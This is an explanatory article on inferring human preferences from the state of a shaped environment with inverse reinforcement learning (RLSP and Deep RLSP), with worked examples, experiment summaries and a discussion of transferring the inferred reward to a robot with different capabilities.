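# Inferring human preferences from a shaped environment and transferring them to a robot with different capabilities

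## Reading preferences from a room and handing them to a robot

People arrange the places where they live and work, so the state of a kitchen or workshop is evidence of what they value. A robot can try to estimate the preferences that produced that state and act on the estimate. Estimating them is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from its behaviour or from the results of that behaviour. Acting on the estimate raises a separate difficulty, because the robot differs from the person who arranged the place in body, reach, speed and knowledge.

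*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room with a vase in the middle of the floor. Its owner, Alice, has asked it to go to the purple door but forgot to tell it not to break anything on the way. The shortest route goes through the vase. But Alice has been crossing this room for some time, and the vase is still intact. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) reason that if Alice did not care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. So she probably wants it whole, and the robot should go around it.

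Some things in the room are better evidence of preferences than others. A vase gathers dust under almost any preferences, so the robot learns very little from the dust. An intact vase on a busy path is stronger evidence, because keeping it intact takes effort that few sets of preferences would lead someone to make. A basket of apples beside an apple tree is stronger still, because someone must have put the apples there, and the robot might infer a task to continue as well as something to leave alone. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, add the example of shoes lined up at an entrance.

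The preference about the vase is a frame preference, meaning one about what should stay as it is while the robot does its task. People rarely state these preferences, partly because there are so many and partly because their homes already satisfy them. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and loses none if it knocks over the wine cabinet while rushing.

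### States, rewards and noisy choices

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is something an agent can do in it. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, for choosing an action in each state. A reward function gives each state (or each pair of state and action) a number for how much someone values it. Researchers usually combine the states S, the actions A, the dynamics T and the reward r into a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

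Most of the work on rooms and vases assumes that the reward is linear in features, the measured properties of a state:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) might list the number of broken vases, whether the agent is standing on a carpet, and whether it is at the purple door. The weights θ represent the preferences. Someone with weights of −3, 0 and +1 dislikes broken vases, is indifferent to carpets and wants to be at the door. Alice's request also amounts to a reward function, called the specified reward, with a positive weight on the door and zero on everything else.

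Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward that best explains an agent's policy or its demonstrated trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The robot in Alice's room sees only a single state, s_0, at the moment Alice switches it on. The room is a shaped environment, meaning that its present state results in part from a human acting on her preferences, so s_0 is the last state of a trajectory that the robot missed. With Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, the robot reasons over the pasts that could have led to s_0.

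To get from behaviour to reward, the robot also needs an assumption about how well people choose. The usual one is that they are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. In the version that Jeon and colleagues give, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β · value of c) / (sum of exp(β · value) over all the options)

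The sum runs over the choice set, which contains every option the human is assumed to have had. β sets how reliably she chooses. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best option. At moderate values, she is erratic when little is at stake but becomes more reliable as the stakes rise.

Suppose the detour round the vase lowers Alice's total value by 1 unit, and β is 1. If she puts no value on the vase, she takes the detour on 27% of crossings. If breaking the vase would lower her total value by 3 units, she takes it on 88%. One detour is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if she cares about the vase as if she doesn't. If the vase is still whole after five crossings, she must have taken the detour each time, and the ratio rises to roughly 377. If a heavy table blocks the direct path, she has to take the detour whether or not she cares about the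 vase, so the intact vase is no evidence of her preference.

### Two problems and two agents

The table matters because it changes what Alice could do without changing what she wants. Any method that learns from a room must keep her abilities separate from her preferences, in both inference and transfer. Inferring Alice's reward from the observed state requires a model of her available actions and what they would have led to. Turning that reward into good behaviour by the robot requires a model of the robot. We can therefore represent the human as (S, A_H, T_H) and the robot as (S, A_R, T_R), with one reward function over the states they share.

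*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a precedent for this notation. It gives the two agents separate action sets and a common reward, but a single joint dynamics, because its human and robot act in the same world at the same time. Here, Alice finishes shaping the environment before the robot arrives, so it is cleaner to give each agent its own dynamics.

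In the running example, the human can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below a third, one of each when it is between a third and two thirds, and two paperclips when it is above that. If the robot sees the human make two staples, it concludes that θ is under a third, uses the average of one sixth, and makes 90 staples. At that estimate, the staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch would be worth 50. The human never made 90 of anything, so the robot had no action to copy, but it could still use the reward it had inferred.

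In the same example, a human with θ = 0.4 makes one of each. The robot averages over the whole middle range, estimates θ as 0.5, and makes 50 of each. She values that at 50, but 90 staples would have been worth 54 to her. Her three options were too coarse to separate 0.4 from 0.5, which hardly mattered for her own choice but led the robot to choose the less valuable option.

An agent's capabilities are what it can bring about, and two agents can differ in them in several ways.

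| Difference | Where it enters the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A_H and A_R | Alice can climb the stairs and the robot cannot |
| Effects | T_H and T_R | The same push slides a chair for Alice and topples it for the robot |
| Effort | A cost on actions | Sorting screws by size wears Alice out and uses a little of the robot's battery |
| Speed | How many steps each agent gets in an hour | The robot clears a table in the time Alice needs to find a cloth |
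| Perception | Not in (S, A, T) | The robot's camera picks up a crack too fine for Alice to see |
| Knowledge | Not in (S, A, T) | Alice does not know that the damp wall is ruining her books |

The reward that Shah and colleagues use depends on the state and not on the action, so their model counts effort only through the time it takes. The model also assumes an agent who sees the true state and knows the dynamics. People often don't, so the model must be extended to account for limits in their perception and knowledge. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people with false beliefs and biases in a simple gridworld (a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time), and finds that a few observed actions often fail to single out one set of preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues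 study a human who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her reward and show that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Their robot watches her as she improves, whereas a robot with only s_0 sees just where she ended up.

Evidence about a preference can be missing because the human and the robot differ in policy or because they differ in capabilities, and the two are easy to confuse. Shah and colleagues tested a room in which the vase stands far from Alice's route and directly on the robot's. When the robot knew Alice's starting point, their algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase. When it instead treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the pasts it considered passed by the vase, and it went around. A rough way to tell the two causes apart is to ask whether Alice could have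 produced the missing evidence on a different errand. In this room she could have, because she and the robot move in the same way. But if the vase were on a ledge three metres up, no errand would have taken her near enough to break it, so a robot with a long arm could not learn to avoid breaking it from her possible past routes, however many it considered.

### From Alice's room to the robot's actions

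The works above suggest an argument for letting a robot act on what it infers from a room. They supply the parts of the reconstruction below, but none of them states the argument in this form.

1. People act on their surroundings to satisfy their preferences.
2. The observed state, together with a model of the human, therefore reveals a reward function.
3. That reward does not depend on the body that pursued it.
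4. A robot that optimises that reward with its own capabilities does what the human wants.

Premise 1 fails when people's effort doesn't reflect their preferences. Shah and colleagues point out that we value the oxygen in the air but did nothing to put it there. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his messy room.

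Premise 2 fails when the model of the human is wrong, because the robot then attributes to Alice's preferences what came from her limits or mistakes. The risk seems considerable. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports that a robot may misjudge both a person's skill and their preferences if its list of hypotheses is incomplete. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a bad model of the human could end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Doing without a model doesn't solve the problem either. Rohin Shah told AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, that an algorithm that learns the human's way of planning and her reward together, with no other information, can reproduce her behaviour perfectly well. But in his experiments, optimising the learned reward by itself earned about zero true reward on average,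 roughly what a random reward would earn.

The argument for premise 3 goes back to Stuart Russell, one of the founders of IRL. As Arora and Doshi report it, a reward function transfers better than a policy because even a small change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function as good as before. They say the reward function can be used unchanged when the two agents share an environment and goals, and remains "a useful basis" when the agents differ mildly. A person and a one-armed wheeled robot may well differ more than mildly. The premise fails when Alice values something only because of her body, as when she likes the cups on the low shelf because she can't reach the high one.

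Premise 4 has to be read as giving the robot the aim that Alice gets what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that people's behaviour in the morning conveys a desire for coffee, but nobody wants a robot that wants coffee. Even when read this way, the premise fails if the robot's best plan leads to states that Alice's choices never tested, or if she now wants the room changed.

The argument also uses "that reward" in two senses. In premise 3 it has to mean what Alice actually values, and in premise 4 it means whatever the robot estimated. These can differ because, as Arora and Doshi note, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. The part of a reward that the available evidence can determine is called identifiable, and the rest is guesswork or prior assumption. A wrong guess may do no harm if the robot has Alice's capabilities and takes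 on the same tasks, because the rewards that fit her behaviour well can all lead to much the same behaviour again. If the robot has different capabilities, those rewards may lead to different behaviour. It therefore needs a transferable reward, one whose best policy is still good by Alice's true reward when the dynamics change. Suppose two explanations fit Alice's detours equally well: she values the vase, or she dislikes the cold tiles around it. A robot that walks as she does will go round in either case, but a drone that has inferred only a dislike of the tiles will fly straight over, and its downdraught may knock the vase over.

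## Inferring a reward from one observed state

Alice's robot sees only the state s_0 and must infer which preferences would have led her to leave the room like that. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a direct but computationally infeasible method, which is to simulate what Alice would have done under every possible reward function and keep the functions that can produce a room like the real one. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), published by Shah and colleagues in 2019, gets a similar answer with a calculation that a computer can finish, at least in a small world.

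### How the simulated Alice plans

The Boltzmann-rational rule gives the probability of a choice once each option has a value. But Alice crosses her room many times, and the value of each step depends on what she will do after it. RLSP handles this with maximum causal entropy IRL. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derives this method from an older principle in statistics. When several probability distributions fit the data, the principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one, because it assumes the least beyond the data.

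The data here are feature totals. If the reward is linear in the features, a policy with the same average totals as Alice earns the same reward as she does, whatever her weights are. Usually no optimal policy matches an imperfect person's totals, but many partly random policies do. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of these and prove that it has the Boltzmann form. They also tested the method on five deliberately noisy simulated flights of a hovering helicopter. A controller from an earlier method did badly because no cost function has an optimal flight that matches the features of those flights. The controller from the maximum causal entropy model did at least as well as the flights it had learned from, and often better.

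"Causal" means that Alice, the simulated person, chooses each action having seen only the states so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without this restriction, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories adds a bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes, which makes Alice seek risk. In a deterministic environment, the two versions give the same result.

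Let T be the number of steps Alice took before the robot arrived, so that she started in the state s_-T and finished in s_0. (T has also stood for the dynamics, so the formulas here write those as P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′.) For a given set of weights θ, the model of Alice is

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_t+1(s′)

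Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at step t, V_t(s) is the value of being in that state, and π_t is her policy. The third line is the soft Bellman backup, which sets the value of an action to the reward of the present state plus the average value of the states the action may lead to. It is called "soft" because the second line sets V to the logarithm of the summed exponentials of Q, where an ordinary planner would use the largest Q. This logarithm is close to the largest Q when one action has a much higher Q than the rest, and somewhat above it when several are close. Since the value at each step depends on the value at the next, the computer starts at the last step, after which no rewards are counted, and works backwards.

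Alice's five crossings can serve as an illustration. With a detour that costs her 1 and an intact vase worth either 0 or 3 to her, the earlier calculation favoured "she cares" by about 377 to 1, but it treated each trip as an independent choice. In RLSP the trips are not independent. The reward attaches to states, so a broken vase goes on costing her something for as long as it is broken. Suppose it costs her 3 on the trip when it breaks and 3 more on every later trip. (RLSP would count the detour as extra steps, but a flat cost of 1 keeps the sums short.) Working back from the last trip gives these values while the vase is whole:

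| Trips left | Value of the detour | Value of the short path | Chance that she takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −3.00 | 88.1% |
| 2 | −1.87 | −5.69 | 97.8% |
| 3 | −2.85 | −8.37 | 99.6% |
| 4 | −3.85 | −11.06 | 99.9% |
| 5 | −4.85 | −13.75 | 99.99% |

In the second row, with one trip left and the vase whole, Alice's position is worth ln(e^−1 + e^−3), or −0.87, so a detour now is worth −1 − 0.87 = −1.87. The short path is worth −3 − 3 + 0.31 = −5.69. She loses 3 now and 3 again on the final trip, and the 0.31 is the soft value of then choosing freely between a path with reward 0 and one with reward −1.

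Multiplying the last column gives an 86% chance that the vase survives all five trips. If Alice puts no value on it, the chance is 0.14%, so the ratio is now about 610 to 1. If the broken vase had reduced her reward by 3 only once, when it broke, the ratio would have been about 20 to 1, because an Alice who breaks it early can then use the short path without further penalty. The strength of the evidence therefore depends a good deal on whether Alice minds breaking the vase or having a broken one, and the person who writes the features decides that in advance.

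In the model, Alice also plans as well on her first step as on her last. If she was still learning her way around, like the people Abdel Sadek and colleagues model, some of what the robot sees in s_0 may be left over from her early mistakes.

### Adding up the pasts

The model gives the probability of any complete trajectory: multiply the probability of the starting state by the probability of each action and of each result. The robot saw none of these steps. RLSP therefore sums over all of them:

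p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(s_-T) · π_-T(a_-T | s_-T) · P(s_-T+1 | s_-T, a_-T) · … · P(s_0 | s_-1, a_-1)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that ends in the observed state. In the five-trip example only one sequence leaves the vase whole, but in a room with carpets and several doors, a great many sequences end in the observed state. A reward function has a high likelihood if the behavior it predicts tends to end in s_0. The robot learns little from most of the carpets in such a room, because Alice would have left the same final state whether she liked them or not.

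Jeon and colleagues recast the same inference as a choice, as if Alice had picked s_0. The state then stands for an equal mixture of all the trajectories that could have ended there. RLSP instead weights each trajectory by its probability, so one in which she wandered aimlessly counts for less than one in which she walked to the door.

The next task is to find the θ that makes s_0 most probable. RLSP does this by gradient ascent, meaning that it starts from some weights, works out which small change would raise ln p(s_0 | θ) fastest, makes the change and repeats. The gradient turns out to be an average over pasts:

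gradient of ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past | s_0, θ) · (gradient of ln p(past | θ))

Each term in the second bracket is what ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL would compute if the robot had watched that past happen. In a deterministic world, it equals the feature totals along that past minus the expected totals for a person with weights θ starting from the same state. Lindner and colleagues describe the result as a pull towards what the person must have done and away from what she would do if the current guess were right, and this pull disappears when the two match.

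In the five-trip example, the weight on broken vases starts at 0. A simulated Alice with that weight has a broken vase on 4.6 of the five trips on average. In the only past that fits s_0, she has a broken vase on none of them, so the gradient is −4.6 and the weight falls. At a weight of −3, the simulated average is 0.17 trips, so the gradient is −0.17 and the weight keeps falling. The gradient never reaches zero, because a more negative weight always makes the vase's survival slightly more likely. If only the likelihood were used, the weight would go to minus infinity.

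Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior over the weights, which makes extreme values improbable. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weight in this example would settle at about −1.6. The robot can infer from the room that the weight is negative, but the size of the weight depends heavily on the prior. That may matter once the robot has to trade off a vase against something else.

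### Computing the sum

Adding up the pasts one at a time is out of the question. With five actions and 20 steps there are about 95 trillion action sequences. But two pasts that reach the same state at the same step have identical prospects from there, so the computer can merge them and carry a single running total for each state. This is dynamic programming, and one round goes as follows:

1. Work backwards from the robot's arrival to get V_t, Q_t and the policy π_t for the current weights.
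2. Work backwards again to get F_t(s), the feature totals that Alice would expect to run up from state s at step t until the robot arrives. At the last step F_0(s) = f(s). Before that, F_t(s) is f(s) plus the average of F_t+1 over her possible actions and their results.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to get p(s_t), the probability that she is in each state at each step. Alongside it, keep G_t(s_t), which adds up the gradient contributions of all the pasts that reach that state, each multiplied by its probability.
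4. Divide G_0(s_0) by p(s_0). The result is the gradient. Add the gradient of the log prior, adjust the weights and go back to the first step.

The contribution of a single action in the third step is

g(s, a) = f(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · F_t+1(s′) − F_t(s)

This is how much choosing action a shifts the expected feature totals from what Alice would have expected before she chose. It averages over everything that a might have led to, regardless of what happened next, so luck doesn't affect it. Ziebart and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's feature totals from recorded trajectories, and good and bad luck cancel out over many recordings. Luck doesn't cancel out when there is only a single final state, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact gradient.

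The method returns one set of weights and doesn't indicate how sure the robot should be about each. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole range of plausible weights. In early trials it was slower and noisier, and they averaged its samples into a single estimate anyway, so they tested it no further. They suggest better uses for the full range, such as acting cautiously where a weight is uncertain or asking Alice about it. Those uses seem especially worthwhile for a robot that can reach states Alice never visited, because the rewards that fit her behaviour may assign different values to those states.

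### What the robot has to know beforehand

A single state carries this much information only because the robot already knows a great deal, starting with the environment's dynamics. Suppose the short path breaks the vase on only half of the trips that use it, and again treat the five trips as independent. An Alice who doesn't care about the vase now leaves it whole 10% of the time. One who values it at 3 leaves it whole 35% of the time, since her expected loss from taking the short path is only 1.5 and she has less reason to avoid it. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 377 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. A robot that wrongly believed the short path always breaks the vase would overestimate the strength of its evidence by a factor of more than 100.

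Knowing the dynamics also lets the robot distinguish what Alice did from what happened by itself. A robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but doesn't know that dust settles, will conclude that she keeps hers dusty on purpose. A robot that knows nothing about the dynamics could at best look for regularities and try to preserve them. Most cliffs have no warning signs, so it might object when somebody puts one up. It can't learn the dynamics from s_0, as Shah and Krasheninnikov point out, because a single state contains no examples of change.

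The other requirement is a good set of features. Many rewards fit even a full recording of behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and one final state narrows the possibilities even less. If the reward could be any function of the state, Lindner and colleagues expect the inference to produce a useless one, such as 1 for s_0 and 0 for every other state. Limiting the reward to a short list of features prevents this, but it also excludes any preference that the features don't capture. For example, no choice of weights can protect vases if the features don't register them.

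How a feature is worded can affect the inferred reward. Lindner and colleagues tested a crude alternative to RLSP that ignores the past and rewards states for having the features of s_0. It failed in the vase room because the feature counted broken vases, and s_0 had none, so the feature's weight was zero. They think counting unbroken vases would probably have fixed this. RLSP worked with the original feature because it compares the intact vase with the broken one that an indifferent Alice would have left behind.

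Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and say that they made them to show that the information is there.

### Tests in small worlds

The researchers tested the inference in gridworlds small enough for a computer to list every state. For each gridworld, they defined a true reward, a specified reward that omits part of it, the state Alice started from and the state she left behind. No real person shaped these gridworlds, so the tests can show whether the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in a real home.

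Testing the inferred reward alone would have been uninformative, because RLSP assumes that Alice was heading for s_0 and so tends to rate s_0 highest. A robot that starts there will stay put. The researchers therefore added the inferred reward to the specified one, had the robot plan for the sum, and measured how much true reward it earned compared with the best possible policy. They also tested three other robots for comparison. One followed only the specified reward. Another was also penalized for any deviation from the features of s_0. The third used relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

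| Test | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

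The room with the vase is the least informative of these. RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot goes around the vase, but a robot that is only penalized for change also avoids it. RLSP also gives carpets a small positive weight. Alice's likely routes to her door happen to cross them, so the algorithm wrongly infers that she likes walking on them.

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train moves at every step unless it is broken, so the robot with the deviation penalty breaks it at once to keep it where it was. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, because a preference about it would not help explain s_0, but it gives broken trains a negative weight. The robot with relative reachability also avoids breaking the train, because the damage can't be undone.

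In the apple test, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no instructions. The environment has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in baskets, a negative weight on apples left on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. Only the first is in the true reward, but the robot still harvests apples as it should. Neither penalty method could have produced this behavior, because a penalty can only discourage actions.

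The battery test has a side effect that Alice wants. The train is now unbreakable, but it stops unless it gets a new battery within ten steps. Two spare batteries were available at the start, and one is left at s_0. In the easy version the specified reward already includes keeping the train running, while in the hard version it covers only the purple door. Both penalties treat using a battery as damage. In the hard version they let the train run down, and in the easy version they succeed only if the penalty is weak enough that the robot uses the battery anyway. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train kept running, so the robot supplies it with a new battery in both versions.

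RLSP succeeds with reward weights that are not quite right, though. It infers that Alice wants the train to run and also that she doesn't want batteries lying around, because the two preferences are almost impossible to tell apart in this world. The error is harmless here, and the test can't reveal it, because the robot can only put batteries in the train. A robot that could also throw batteries away would have a reason to do so.

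These results are limited evidence for RLSP because the researchers built the worlds to display its properties. They also tuned the balance between the specified reward and the added term for every method, which is possible only when someone knows the true reward. The methods have different aims and requirements, too. The penalties try to limit damage without knowing what anyone wants, and relative reachability needs no hand-written features. RLSP also fails one further test, in a room where the vase is far from Alice's route. Still, the apple and battery tests show that RLSP can tell changes Alice would welcome from those she wouldn't, which the penalties cannot do. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues, whose team included three of the original researchers, tested a version in the same worlds that samples possible pasts instead of summing over all of them. With the same hand-written features,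 it behaved as RLSP had in every world.

### Where Alice started and how long she had

In the tests above, the robot knew Alice's starting state. Usually it wouldn't, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests treating every starting state as equally likely. The robot still behaved well, and the inferred weights changed sensibly. The penalty on broken vases shrank because the robot now considered many pasts in which Alice never came near the vase and so had no chance to break it. The reward for apples in baskets also shrank, since some apples might have been there before she began. The penalty on broken trains grew slightly, perhaps because Alice might have started closer to the train and had more opportunities to step on it.

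Considering a wider range of possible pasts removed the spurious preference for carpets. When the starting state was known, only a few pasts fit the observation, and nearly all of them involved crossing carpets, so RLSP wrongly inferred a preference from this coincidence. In the battery world, the wider range introduced an error. That world was set up so that Alice must have supplied the battery two steps before the robot arrived. If the train had started with very little charge, she must have let it stop, so RLSP gave a slightly positive weight to the train losing its charge. The robot still delivered the battery.

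The number of steps, T, matters more. To test its effect, the researchers ran RLSP with a wrong value of T and had the robot act on the inferred reward. They kept the starting state uncertain because, when it is known, RLSP can often detect that the starting state, final state and T are incompatible.

If T is too small, the robot learns very little, because one or two actions could have served almost any goal. If T is too large, the effect depends on the kind of preference. A vase assumed to have survived 100 steps is stronger evidence than one that has survived ten, so the robot becomes surer about what it should leave alone. For tasks, a large T weakens the evidence. Two picked apples suggest that Alice is keen to harvest if she had only a few steps, but over 100 steps they suggest indifference, since she could have picked many more. In the battery world, a T of 100 implies that she waited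 until about the 98th step to put the battery in, which no reward function explains well.

At worst, the robot in these tests did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone, and Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong T does no harm. That may not be true in other settings. Falling back on the specified rewards was tolerable because they were only incomplete, and the researchers say the robustness may be specific to their gridworlds. People make long plans that contain shorter ones, and a robot whose T covers only the end of a long plan might infer a bad reward. Lindner and colleagues, including Shah, later wrote that a wrong T could cause bad results.

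A real home has no obvious T. Alice may have lived there for ten years, but she put the vase on its table last spring and washed the dishes an hour ago. Inferring her preferences from the intact vase calls for a T that reaches back to last spring, while the clean dishes call for a T of about an hour.

### The day before a move

RLSP has another problem that changing T cannot fix. It assumes that Alice was planning for a period that ended exactly when the robot was switched on, so its formulas assign zero value to everything after s_0. Under this assumption, if she put effort into something, either it had already benefited her by then or she values the result for its own sake.

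In one of Rohin Shah's examples, the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of packed boxes. Packing took effort, and few rewards would lead someone to do it. The obvious explanation is that she will need the boxes the next day, but RLSP assumes she planned only up to the moment the robot arrived, so it may well infer that she likes having boxes in her living room. A robot acting on that inference would leave the boxes there on moving day and might even pack more.

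The same assumption also affects what the robot infers from the intact vase. In the five-trip table, Alice is least careful on her last trip, with an 88% chance of a detour, because a vase broken then would lower her reward for only that one trip. If she expected to go on living there, she would be about as careful on the fifth trip as on the first.

RLSP took its fixed end point from maximum causal entropy IRL, where the assumption is easier to defend. A person demonstrating how to park a car stops once it is parked, but Alice keeps living in her room after the robot arrives. Maximum causal entropy IRL also works without an end point. Gleave and Toyer cover the infinite-horizon case, in which the policy no longer depends on how much time is left. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which studies very large numbers of interacting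 agents, uses a related version that has no end point and scores behaviour by its long-run average reward.

An infinite horizon would let the robot consider that the boxes are for later use, but its dynamics model would still need to include the fact that people move house and what they use boxes for. Otherwise, its best explanation would remain that the person likes boxes.

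## Simulating the past with learned models, and the one-body assumption

RLSP keeps a running total for every state at every step, so it works only where a computer can list all the states. That is impossible for a kitchen, or even for one jointed arm whose angles vary continuously. Deep Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (Deep RLSP), the sampling version from Lindner and colleagues, instead uses neural networks to generate likely pasts. These networks need examples of how an agent's actions change the world. In the main experiments, the agent that produced s_0 and the agent that learned from it had the same body, so one set of examples served for both, but a person and a robot would each need their own set.

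### Simulating backwards from the observed state

Deep RLSP also simulates backwards in time, using two more networks. The inverse policy predicts which action led to a given state, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the previous state from that action and the given state. If a robot finds a clean mug upside down on a draining rack, the inverse policy might predict the action "put the mug down", and the inverse dynamics model might predict a hand holding a wet mug just above the rack. The algorithm alternates between the two networks to go back one step at a time.

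After T steps it turns round. From the earliest state it has reached, it simulates forwards with the policy it has trained for its current reward weights. The difference between the two simulations tells it how to change the weights:

gradient ≈ (average feature totals of the backward paths) − (average feature totals of the forward paths)

This is the same weight update as in RLSP, estimated from samples. Suppose a runner is moving at 4 metres per second in s_0, and the backward simulation gives speeds of 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 for the three steps before, so the four speeds total 15.4. If the current weights don't reward running, the forward simulation might start at 3.7 and slow to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.8, for a total of 8.5. The difference is 6.9, so the weight on speed goes up. In the next round, the runner keeps more of its speed in the forward simulation, and the difference shrinks.

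The algorithm must keep retraining the inverse policy as the weights change. Whether the mug's owner placed it on the rack or dropped it there depends on what she tends to do, which depends on what she wants. Deep RLSP therefore trains the forward policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward and fits the inverse policy to the transitions the forward policy produces.

Errors accumulate in the backward simulation because each guess starts from the previous one. Lindner and colleagues therefore begin with a short horizon and lengthen it during training. At first the algorithm simulates only the last moments before s_0, and by the time it simulates longer pasts, its policy and inverse policy already account for those moments. The method still needs a final horizon T, which remains difficult to choose for a real home.

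### Learning the features as well

A designer wrote RLSP's features by hand. Deep RLSP learns them with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the state from that list. These numbers are the features f(s), and the reward is still a weighted sum of them.

If a neural network learned the whole reward, it would again learn the useless reward that values only s_0, because that reward makes s_0 as probable as possible and a single observation can't contradict it. A robot with this reward would try to restore the room to the way it first saw it. If it couldn't, it would value all other states equally, whether one cup was out of place or the room was on fire.

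The linear reward makes this outcome harder to reach, because weights that favour s_0 also favour other states with similar features. If the list of numbers captures speed, for example, a weight on speed rewards running in general. But this depends on the compression keeping the right information. The autoencoder learns to reproduce states accurately on average, so it may lose details that people care about but that change little of the state, such as a hairline crack in a vase.

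### Tests on simulated bodies

The main experiments used three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in reinforcement learning research. The Inverted Pendulum is a cart that must keep a pole upright, the Half-Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and the Hopper has a single leg. Lindner and colleagues trained a policy for each task on its true reward, then gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states sampled from that policy. They also tried a Half-Cheetah that runs backwards. To evaluate an inferred reward, they trained a new policy on it and measured how much true reward that policy earned.

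The Half-Cheetah and the Hopper both learned to move forwards, but not as well as they did when trained on the true reward. The researchers also compared Deep RLSP with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL had an advantage because it was given actions as well as states, but it learned a very good policy only for the pendulum, the simplest task.

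On the Hopper, the scores did not match the behavior in the videos. The Deep RLSP policies hopped but often fell over, which ended the trial, while the GAIL policies scored higher by standing still or toppling slowly. When the researchers penalized falls instead of ending the trial, the Deep RLSP policies scored much better.

They also ran ablations, which are versions of the method with parts removed, to test whether simulating the past helped. One was the crude method that had failed in the vase room, here rewarding resemblance to the average of the observed states. It did surprisingly well at running and sometimes beat the full algorithm, though it failed badly on the pendulum. The running tests are therefore weak evidence for simulating the past. Lindner and colleagues point out in a 2021 post about the work that a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as positions, so a single state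 of a running figure includes its direction and speed. That kind of information is missing from the arrangement of a room that Alice left an hour ago.

Better evidence comes from behaviours that are hard to specify in a reward function. The researchers used an algorithm that discovers skills without being given a task, and chose two of the Half-Cheetah skills it found: making big leaps and balancing on the front leg. From a single state of the balancing skill, Deep RLSP learned the broad outline of the behaviour, though the head sometimes touched the ground. The ablations produced nothing resembling either skill. There was no true reward to measure against, so the researchers judged these results mainly by watching videos.

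The "human" that shaped these states was always another trained policy, acting in the same simulator as the learner. For the running and balancing tasks, that policy was trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning that Deep RLSP uses to model the human. So the experiments show that the method can recover some behaviour from very little evidence when its model of the demonstrator is nearly right, but not how well it works when a person shaped the state.

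### Where the human and the robot are the same agent

Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, defines the problem with two agents, a human H who acts and a robot R who sees the final state. The implementation of Deep RLSP merges them into one in several places.

| Part of Deep RLSP | Source in the MuJoCo experiments | What a person and a robot would need |
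|---|---|---|
| Features | Random movements of the one body | States that either agent can bring about |
| Forward dynamics | The simulator of that body | The human's for inference, the robot's for planning |
| Inverse dynamics | The same random movements | The human's |
| Forward policy | Reinforcement learning in the simulator | The human's |
| Inverse policy | Transitions from the forward policy | The human's |
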